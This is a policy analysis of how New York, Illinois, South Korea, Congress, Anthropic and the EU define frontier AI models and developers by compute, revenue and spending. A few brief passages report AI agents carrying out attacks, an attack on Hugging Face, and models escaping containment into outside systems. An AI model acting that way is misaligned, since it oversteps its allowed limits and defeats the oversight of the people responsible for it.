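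### The RAISE Act of June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that its developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also covered a model that its developer made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, at a compute cost above $5 million.

The $100 million test worked much like the one in SB 1047. But unlike SB 53, which applies only to foundation models, the New York definition applied to any AI model, so it could have included a very large model built for a single scientific task.

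The clause on distillation covered models that compute thresholds usually miss, but only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its parent. The New York State Senate's first version of the bill set no minimum cost, so the clause could have covered a student's project. The $5 million minimum fixed this but made coverage depend on the price of computing. If a developer distils a frontier model into one with 30 billion parameters, using 36 trillion tokens, training takes about 6.5 × 10^24 operations. At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, the run costs $6.5 million and the model is covered. At Heim and Koessler's lower price of $70 million, the run costs $4.5 million, which is below the minimum.

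The clause also had a limited effect because the act imposed duties only on a "large developer", defined as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A startup that distilled another company's model for $8 million would have had a frontier model but no duties. In practice, the clause mainly affected large companies that made smaller versions of their own models.

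### Why New York changed it

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her complaint applies more to the duties than to the definitions, which contained exact figures. The duties would have required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and barred them from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

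Governor Hochul also wanted New York's law to match California's. The National Law Review reports that she negotiated the change to a revenue test, meant to create "a unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests the closer match could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

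The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending act, repeals and replaces the earlier article. The table compares the two versions.

| | Passed in June 2025 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any AI model | Foundation model |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26, including fine-tuning and other later training |
| Training cost | More than $100 million | No test |
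| Distilled models | Covered if the parent is a frontier model and the compute cost exceeds $5 million | No separate rule |
| Who has the full duties | A developer that has spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year |
| Smaller developers of frontier models | No duties | Lighter duties, as in California |
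| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |

Some later summaries still describe the repealed text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, attributes the $100 million cost test and the threshold of 100 people to New York.

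### What the amendments removed and added

The amendments removed the special rule for distilled models. If a large company trains a frontier model and uses 10^25 operations to distil it into a smaller one, New York's duties now apply to the original but not to the smaller model, even if the two are equally capable.

They also moved some developers into the lighter tier. A company that spends $300 million training a frontier model but earns only $200 million a year would have been a large developer under the June text. It is now an ordinary frontier developer, so it does not have to publish a safety framework. The attorney general can seek the act's main civil penalties only from large developers.

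Under the June text, if a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer and took over the duties. The amended act defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company that buys a finished model and trains nothing seems to fall outside the definition. If a company instead buys the developer's whole business, the developer and its new owner are affiliates and their revenues count together.

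The amendments also removed a type of incident that developers had to report. The June text required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that provided evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The act was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so this rule would have been in force by the summer of 2026 and would probably have covered some of that summer's attacks by AI agents. The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline but takes its definition of an incident from SB 53, which generally requires an injury, a catastrophe or deception of the developer.

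The new definitions are wider in other respects. The June text excluded a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $84 million because it cost too little, but the amended text counts it as a frontier model. The amended act also covers companies with less than $500 million in revenue, although it regulates them only lightly.

### Registration and universities

From 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts. It must be renewed every two years, or sooner if this information or the model's owner changes. The company must also pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

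SB 53 has no such register. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which developers consider themselves covered. The list will not show which models they have trained or how much compute they used, and a company that wrongly believes it is exempt will not appear on it.

The office can make rules to implement the act and ask for additional reports, but the act does not expressly let it change the definitions. From January 2028, the office can recommend updates in a yearly report to the legislature.

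The amended act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. The June text had exempted accredited universities wherever they were, so under the amendment a university in Massachusetts whose model operated partly in New York would have lost its exemption. Few universities could pay for 10^26 operations today, but one that did might count as a large frontier developer, because the revenue test includes income from tuition and hospitals.

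### Illinois and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws of this kind. Its definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk are the same in substance as those in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York, and large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement every year. The act does not exempt universities.

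Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently from California and New York. In those two states, it is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. In Illinois, it is someone who trains a frontier model, or "initiates the training" of one, with enough computing power to meet the act's technical specifications. The word "initiates" suggests that a company a month into a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, since the word would have little purpose if the status began only after the total passed 10^26. But because the Illinois wording does not mention intention, the company might argue that it has not yet begun to train a frontier model.

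The date can determine when a company needs its first audit. Only large frontier developers need one, and the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that trained a frontier model in 2026 and first earned more than $500 million in 2027 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, and its duty would start on 31 March. If a company already had the revenue but started its first frontier model in June 2028, its duty would start in September, perhaps before the model was finished.

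The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal use, and examines its internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor does not have to test how dangerous the models are. Among companies with frontier models, the duty to have a yearly audit depends on revenue rather than danger, so a company with $400 million in revenue needs no audit even if its model is dangerous.

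CSIS notes that New York legislators removed a similar requirement from the RAISE bill after fierce opposition, and that California legislators added one to SB 53 and then took it out. Illinois legislators kept theirs but delayed it. They also delayed the duty to publish a framework until January 2028, so the first auditors may be checking documents that the state has just started to require. Most large developers will have written a framework for California or New York by then.

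Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard" because the companies they cover operate nationwide. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws, finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Its author, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument for letting companies write their own frameworks, but it also counts against the definitions, because all three statutes fix the figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million. If one state changes those figures, the common standard will end.

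### South Korea's cumulative test

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes separate tracks for different kinds of AI, including transparency duties for generative AI and safety duties for frontier models. Another category, "high-impact" AI, depends on how people use a system. CSET's English translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists assessing young schoolchildren as one of these uses.

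The category in South Korea's AI Basic Act closest to frontier AI is often called "high-performance" AI. The act leaves its definition to an enforcement decree, which the Ministry of Science and ICT drafted. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the category covers AI systems trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total. The government considered foreign rules, including the American figure of 10^26, when it chose this threshold. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and so come under two sets of rules. The Stimson paper gives the threshold in operations per second, but the threshold is a total number of operations.

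Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that a system had to reach 10^26 operations and also meet criteria that the government would announce in a public notice. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights alongside the compute figure. If a system must meet all of these conditions, reaching 10^26 operations is not enough by itself.

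A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in the EU's systemic-risk category unless its provider rebuts the presumption, whereas South Korea's ministry would presumably have to show that a system met the other conditions as well. If newer models have overtaken one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in early 2025, the older model stays in the EU category until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, but it might leave South Korea's category once its technology was no longer state of the art.

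The difference is greater for an efficient model that was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and equals the best in the world. It is above the EU threshold, and would meet the EU's capability condition even if it were below the threshold. It is outside South Korea's category, however capable it is, because nothing in these accounts of the decree lets the ministry add a system below the compute figure. The Korean test is therefore likely to cover far fewer models.

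An operator of a system in the category must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, manage safety incidents and submit the results to the government. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that a draft notice sets out the additional criteria and these duties. The notice on how to carry out the safety duty was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the act took effect, when the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to postpone it.

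Civil society groups and industry had both complained about the draft decree. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) quotes civil society groups who called the regulation "virtually non-existent", partly because they thought the safety duties covered too few systems. Industry representatives said regulation would make Korean AI less competitive.

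### A bank with a fine-tuned model

Small differences in wording can matter most to companies that do not think of themselves as AI developers. For example, an American bank with $2 billion in annual revenue might download an open model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tune it with 10^24 operations of its own. The fine-tuned model would be a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois, because all three states count the operations used in both the original training and the fine-tuning.

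In California and New York, the bank is probably not a frontier developer, because the threshold applies to compute "the person has used", and the bank used only a hundredth of that amount. The Illinois definition omits those words, so there the bank has arguably trained a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", since the specifications include the original run. If so, its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, and from 2028 it needs a published safety framework and a yearly audit.

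Illinois legislators probably did not intend this. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that they largely modelled their act on the California and New York laws, and a court might read it the same way. But a court could also conclude that legislators who copied nearly everything else left those words out on purpose.

Under the European Commission's one-third rule, the bank would become the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning used more than 10^26 operations. In South Korea, the system's cumulative total would probably exceed the threshold, so the outcome would depend on the further criteria.

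If the bank wrongly assumes that Illinois exempts it, it could owe $1,000 for each day without a disclosure statement, and up to $1 million for a first failure to publish a framework or arrange an audit. If it registers to be safe, it will have to pay a share of the state's costs and will appear on a public list of large frontier developers.

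## Bills in the US Congress that define the developer by revenue and spending, 2026

The three state laws measure a developer's size by revenue alone. The federal proposals of 2026 also count what a company spends on AI, which matters for well-funded developers with little revenue. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Anthropic published its own framework in June and later circulated a draft bill in Congress.

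### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. Because planned spending counts, the rule could cover a new spin-off. If researchers left a large developer, raised $3 billion from investors and budgeted half of it for the first year, the rule would apply to their company at once, even though it had no sales, no model and no past spending.

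A law can add a subsidiary's spending to its parent's, but the usual test is whether one company controls the other. If a large company finances a new developer and supplies its chips but holds only a minority of the shares, the law may treat the two separately.

In a separate draft statute, Ball measures a developer's size by its number of users. The threshold for one section is an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over twelve months, counted across similar products and companies under common control. This threshold would cover a popular developer regardless of its budget, but not one that keeps a powerful model for its own use.

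Small developers of dangerous models remain the main difficulty, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede. If Congress lowered the dollar thresholds enough to cover them, the law would also cover a large part of the software industry, because a company can distil or fine-tune a capable model for a few million dollars. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors instead gave every developer of a very large model some duties, regardless of the company's size.

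### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) defines a frontier model almost exactly as SB 53 does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It defines a frontier developer as an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model or started to. Like the Illinois definition, it omits SB 53's words about compute "the person has used", so a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model might qualify.

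The bill then sorts frontier developers by size. The table combines the bill's definitions with the duties listed in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Both amounts cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
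| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" for ongoing assessment |

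A company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to enter either upper tier. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of very large developers at about five.

The figures are three-year totals, so a company can reach the top tier with an average of about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion a year in spending. The middle tier requires only about $17 million a year in revenue, so whether most companies qualify will depend on their spending. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a company could pay for 14 training runs of that size in three years and stay below $1 billion, if it spent little on anything else.

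The 36-month period ends on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company moves up within weeks of crossing a threshold. In California and New York, it would not move up until the following January.

The bill counts AI development spending when a company pays or incurs it, however the company treats it in its accounts. If a developer buys $3 billion of chips for training and spreads the cost over five years, its accounts show $600 million a year, but the bill counts the full $3 billion. The definition covers training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. It gives no method for dividing the cost of chips that train models for part of the day and serve customers for the rest, so a developer could choose an estimate that favours it. The definition also covers every kind of AI, so a large bank that spent $1 billion on AI for fraud detection could pass the spending test,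 although it would still need to have trained a frontier model.

Obernolte and Trahan added the spending test over the summer. The Institute for Law & AI describes an earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as the product of months of negotiation between them. That draft set a revenue threshold for frontier developers in general, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm McGuireWoods said it mainly targeted developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a rich laboratory with no revenue could have trained frontier models without incurring any obligations, but considers this problem fixed.

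The problem is only partly fixed. Such a laboratory would now have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but both upper tiers still require a minimum revenue. If it spent $12 billion over three years and earned $40 million, it would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger has no revenue requirement, so it would cover this laboratory.

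The definition of an affiliate may also have a gap. Read literally, it covers only control "through an intermediary", so it includes a holding company whose subsidiary owns a developer, but not a parent that owns the developer directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, since companies could easily avoid a rule that ignored direct ownership.

Some parts of the bill apply regardless of the developer's size. A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, even if nobody is hurt, whereas California generally requires an injury. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. This partly answers the objection about small but dangerous developers. But the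 power covers only models above the compute threshold, so the Secretary could not use it on a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

The opinion newsletter amuseonx argues that compliance costs burden small companies most, and compares a firm that has $5 billion in revenue with a better laboratory of 12 engineers. The comparison is misleading for the most expensive duty, because only very large developers need a licensed verifier. It is more relevant to a company about to enter the middle tier. After the law's first year, such a company must find a competent auditor within 90 days of qualifying.

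The federal tiers would also replace stricter state ones. A clause would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and Rep. Trahan's office says its intended targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. A developer with $800 million in annual revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years is a large frontier developer in all three states. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would drop to the lowest tier and no longer have to publish a framework.

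### Why Commerce could only raise the thresholds

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives requires a review at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to publish and explain a decision on whether an increase was warranted. A new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule was published.

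The bill does not explain why the thresholds can be raised but not lowered. This limit keeps decisions about regulating new companies with Congress. If an appointed official could lower the thresholds, firms that had never expected regulation might face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and they could challenge the change under the major questions doctrine. Raising the thresholds only removes duties, so fewer companies would have a reason to sue.

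The limit also addresses a complaint about open-source models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that the first analysis he saw admitted the bill would not end open-source AI but condemned the bill because the regulator could move the thresholds. Under the bill's wording, the regulator could move them only in the direction that helps small developers.

The Under Secretary cannot lower the threshold below 10^26 operations, which fits poorly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold in a law about dangerous abilities. But if a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could only leave the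 threshold at 10^26 and ask Congress to act. It is also unclear whether a later Under Secretary could reverse an excessive increase, since the bill grants no express power to reduce a threshold.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a different approach to the same question in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit any system trained with more than 10^26 operations for government testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. The definition could therefore be broadened or narrowed, though Congress might take as long to pass a resolution as a new law.

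### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework uses a lower compute threshold and a different size test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the dollar amounts as yearly.

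The threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 operations that Anthropic had called "an acceptable starting point" nine months earlier, when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

A developer would need to meet only the framework's revenue test or its spending test, so the framework would cover a laboratory that spends $4 billion a year and sells almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act would put the same laboratory in its lowest tier. But the framework has no lighter tier, so a company with $30 million in revenue that spent $200 million on a model above 10^26 operations would have reporting duties under the FRONTIER Act and none under the framework.

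The lower compute threshold therefore mostly adds models from large companies. For example, if a company with $2 billion in AI revenue trains a cheaper version of its flagship model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the framework covers that model and the FRONTIER Act does not.

The framework's revenue test counts only revenue from AI, which leaves out an oil company that is experimenting with models. But as software companies build AI into more of their products, AI revenue will become harder to separate from the rest. A firm that adds a writing assistant to an accounting program could count all of the program's revenue as AI revenue, a share of it or none.

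### The leaked bill and the objection about start-ups

Anthropic turned the framework into a bill and shared it with a few congressional offices, apparently in September. Politico published the text on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill represented the framework's proposals.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, objected the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. The article itself also describes the draft as classifying models above 10^25 operations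 as frontier systems.

If compute were the only test, Sacks would have a strong argument. Many venture-funded companies could afford 10^25 operations, which cost roughly $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above that threshold to keep rising. A start-up might also cross the threshold by fine-tuning a large open model, if the bill counted the compute used to train the original model.

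The framework's size test removes most of the basis for Sacks's objection. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and a $100 million research budget would have no duties, however much compute it used. The rules would apply only after its AI revenue or research budget had grown tenfold, and by then few people would call it a start-up. Over time, inflation and the spread of AI revenue could bring many established software firms that train their own models under the rules, but that is a smaller concern than the one Sacks raised.

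It is unclear from published accounts whether the bill kept the size test. Baker Botts gives the revenue and spending figures for the framework but not for the bill. Mowshowitz reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, thought the bill and the framework matched closely. His view and the spokesperson's statement make a size test likely. But Bores and others found the bill weaker than the framework in places, so Anthropic did not copy the framework exactly, and Sacks evidently did not think the bill was limited to the largest companies.

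His use of "eventually" also raises the question of who could change the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found rulemaking "almost nonexistent" in the bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the department also could not change the definitions, a threshold of 10^25 would stay in force until Congress passed another law, while more companies crossed it every year. A power to raise thresholds, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would be a simple remedy.

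### Anthropic's reply and promised revisions

Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025, meaning that it used fear of AI to get rules that would hold back its competitors. Co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Amodei, the chief executive, gave a similar reply in August. He said that Anthropic tried to make proposals that slowed down frontier companies and favoured smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and a model's capability.

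Those answers depend on the final text including the exemptions. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to what he saw as the four main criticisms, which concerned state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm needed to use that power, and whether Anthropic had taken account of the summer's incidents. His list, which Mowshowitz quotes, did not include the compute threshold.

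Most of the pressure came from people who thought the bill was too weak. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds mirror California's. Mowshowitz pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met them. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, and said that the draft already required reports when a model escaped containment and got into outside systems.

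He also called the wording of the clause on state laws "not precise enough", and promised to rewrite it and to propose requirements for independent evaluators. Anthropic had not presented a revised bill by 22 October, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Amodei also responded later, and Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #191* that he thought Amodei's answer was better than the company's first attempts. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

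### How the White House chose models and firms

President Trump issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 1 June, the day before OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The order invites developers to give the government access to models before release, which Quartz (2026) contrasts with mandatory review.

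The order's classified tests of cyber ability, described earlier, are not based on compute or company size. A small firm's specialised hacking model could therefore qualify, while a much larger model that is poor at finding software flaws might not. This suits a cyber defence scheme, but developers cannot work out in advance whether their models will be covered.

The government has also restricted particular models without using a general category. Anthropic said that export controls had forced it to halt access to two of its models on 12 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Such an order makes clear which models it covers, but it gives other developers little idea of what would get their own models restricted.

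The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary and applies only to the companies that signed it, so it needs no threshold. NDTV Profit lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the companies that joined Trump in signing. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, so this is not quite a list of frontier developers.

### Where the bills stood in late 2026

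CNA reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October and was out of session until after the November elections. There were competing proposals to the FRONTIER Act in both chambers. House Democrat Josh Gottheimer wanted mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thought outside audits were insufficient, according to amuseonx. His approach would need a definition of "most advanced", and a broad one would be costly because a government agency would have to examine every model it covered.

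Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The News International mentions the bill's subject but not how it defines a model or a developer, so it is unclear whether the bill follows the FRONTIER Act's tiers.

Mowshowitz's *AI #196* of 26 November listed senators calling for action on AI among its contents, which suggests that the main questions were still open. The FRONTIER Act belongs to the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, with the same thresholds or new ones.

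## The same models and companies under each definition

The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all rely on training compute, but developers rarely publish how much they used. Outsiders have to use estimates to work out which models each text covers, and those estimates differ.

### How many models are above each threshold

The latest published count is from May 2026, when CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates, reported about 18 models above 10^25 operations and three above 10^26: GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4.

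Epoch AI also has a longer list of 33 models above 10^25, although the newest are from mid-2025. Epoch AI names another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but could not be ruled out. The 33 models come from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, Mistral, Saudi Aramco and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei.

The two counts may differ partly because one allows more guesswork than the other. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included them because they perform better than models of known size and their developers own enough chips. Without these eight, the list would have 25 models.

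The counts also depend on when two models are treated as separate. The list of 33 has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, although o1 was probably built on a model like GPT-4o. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because R1 is V3 with further training. The European Commission also tends to treat later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an official EU count could be lower than a public list suggests.

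When a developer gives too few details, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that relates score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI removed known models from the data one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, while the actual figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it.

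The count of models above 10^26 is just as sensitive to such errors. Epoch AI's longer list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the California threshold, while the estimates CSIS used put it above. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels the figure speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Only Grok 3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, are well above the threshold. Epoch AI describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

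### Does any model meet California's threshold?

Two explanations of SB 53 disagree about whether any current model meets its threshold of 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that none does, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, report that outside analysts put a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major developers to follow soon.

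Singer and Phillips-Robins are right. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute would have to be more than four times too high for it to fall below the threshold. Brookings also overstates the distance to the threshold, since 10^26 is only 2.6 times the training compute that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

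Brookings also says that SB 53 currently applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This doesn't fit its claim about models, because a company has to train a frontier model, or start to, before its revenue matters. If no company had done so, the law would apply to none. Brookings seems to have counted rich companies that work on advanced AI. Microsoft, for example, has no model on Epoch AI's list even at 10^25. The figure may be about right by now, but only because more companies have probably trained or started training a model above 10^26 since then.

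### Why outsiders cannot settle the question

The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish compute figures, so outsiders can only estimate how much compute those models took to train. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a company that used 4 × 10^25 operations for its largest model in mid-2025 would have used about 2 × 10^26 a year later. But a particular model may not follow the trend, and GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the model before it.

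Officials can find out more than the public about a model's training compute. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to cover the computing resources and energy used in training, and the AI Office can ask to see it. California's SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its compute, even in a transparency report. The best public evidence that a company is a frontier developer under SB 53 may be that it publishes the documents the law requires of one, though a cautious company might publish them even if the law doesn't require it to.

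The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it seems not to have done so by early December 2026. The list would resolve most of these questions for the EU.

Outsiders may not know which models are on the European market. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to the German news site heise, cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

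Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria and internal knowledge. She wants a public taxonomy of the choices providers make about safety, such as when to stop testing. The taxonomy would not reveal how much compute a model took, but her criticism applies to compute too, since each provider estimates the figure used to decide whether it has extra duties.

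### Eight cases compared

The table applies four definitions to the same cases. Mistral Large 4 is a real model, and the other seven cases are hypothetical, with these assumptions:

- The US flagship took 5 × 10^26 operations, is on sale worldwide, and belongs to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending.
- The Chinese model took 3 × 10^25 operations, and anyone can download it.
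- The distilled model took 2 × 10^24 operations and started from fresh weights.
- The biological model took 6 × 10^23 operations and only designs proteins.
- The internal model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and only staff of a large US company use it.
- The laboratory spends $4 billion a year on AI, earns $10 million a year, and has released a leading model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- The agent is a start-up's software, which uses the US flagship through an online service and does not change its weights.

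| Case | Bletchley wording | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship from a large US company | Yes, as one of the most capable models | Yes, above 10^25 and on the EU market | Yes, above 10^26, with full duties because of revenue | Yes, above 10^26, in the top tier |
| Chinese open-weight model | Depends how close it is to the leaders | Yes if available in the EU, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 |
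| Mistral Large 4 | Depends on its capabilities | Unknown, because the token count is unknown | Almost certainly not, since it would need about 340 trillion tokens | Almost certainly not, for the same reason |
| Small distilled model | Not unless it matches the leaders | Not by compute, but the Commission could designate it | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 |
| Biological design model | Possibly, as narrow AI that could cause harm | No, not general-purpose | No, not a foundation model | No, not a foundation model |
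| Model used only inside its developer | Yes, if capable enough | Depends on where and how staff use it | Yes, but no transparency report | Yes, but no transparency report |
| Rich laboratory with little revenue | Yes, its model is among the leaders | Yes if the model is on the EU market | Lighter duties only | Lowest tier only |
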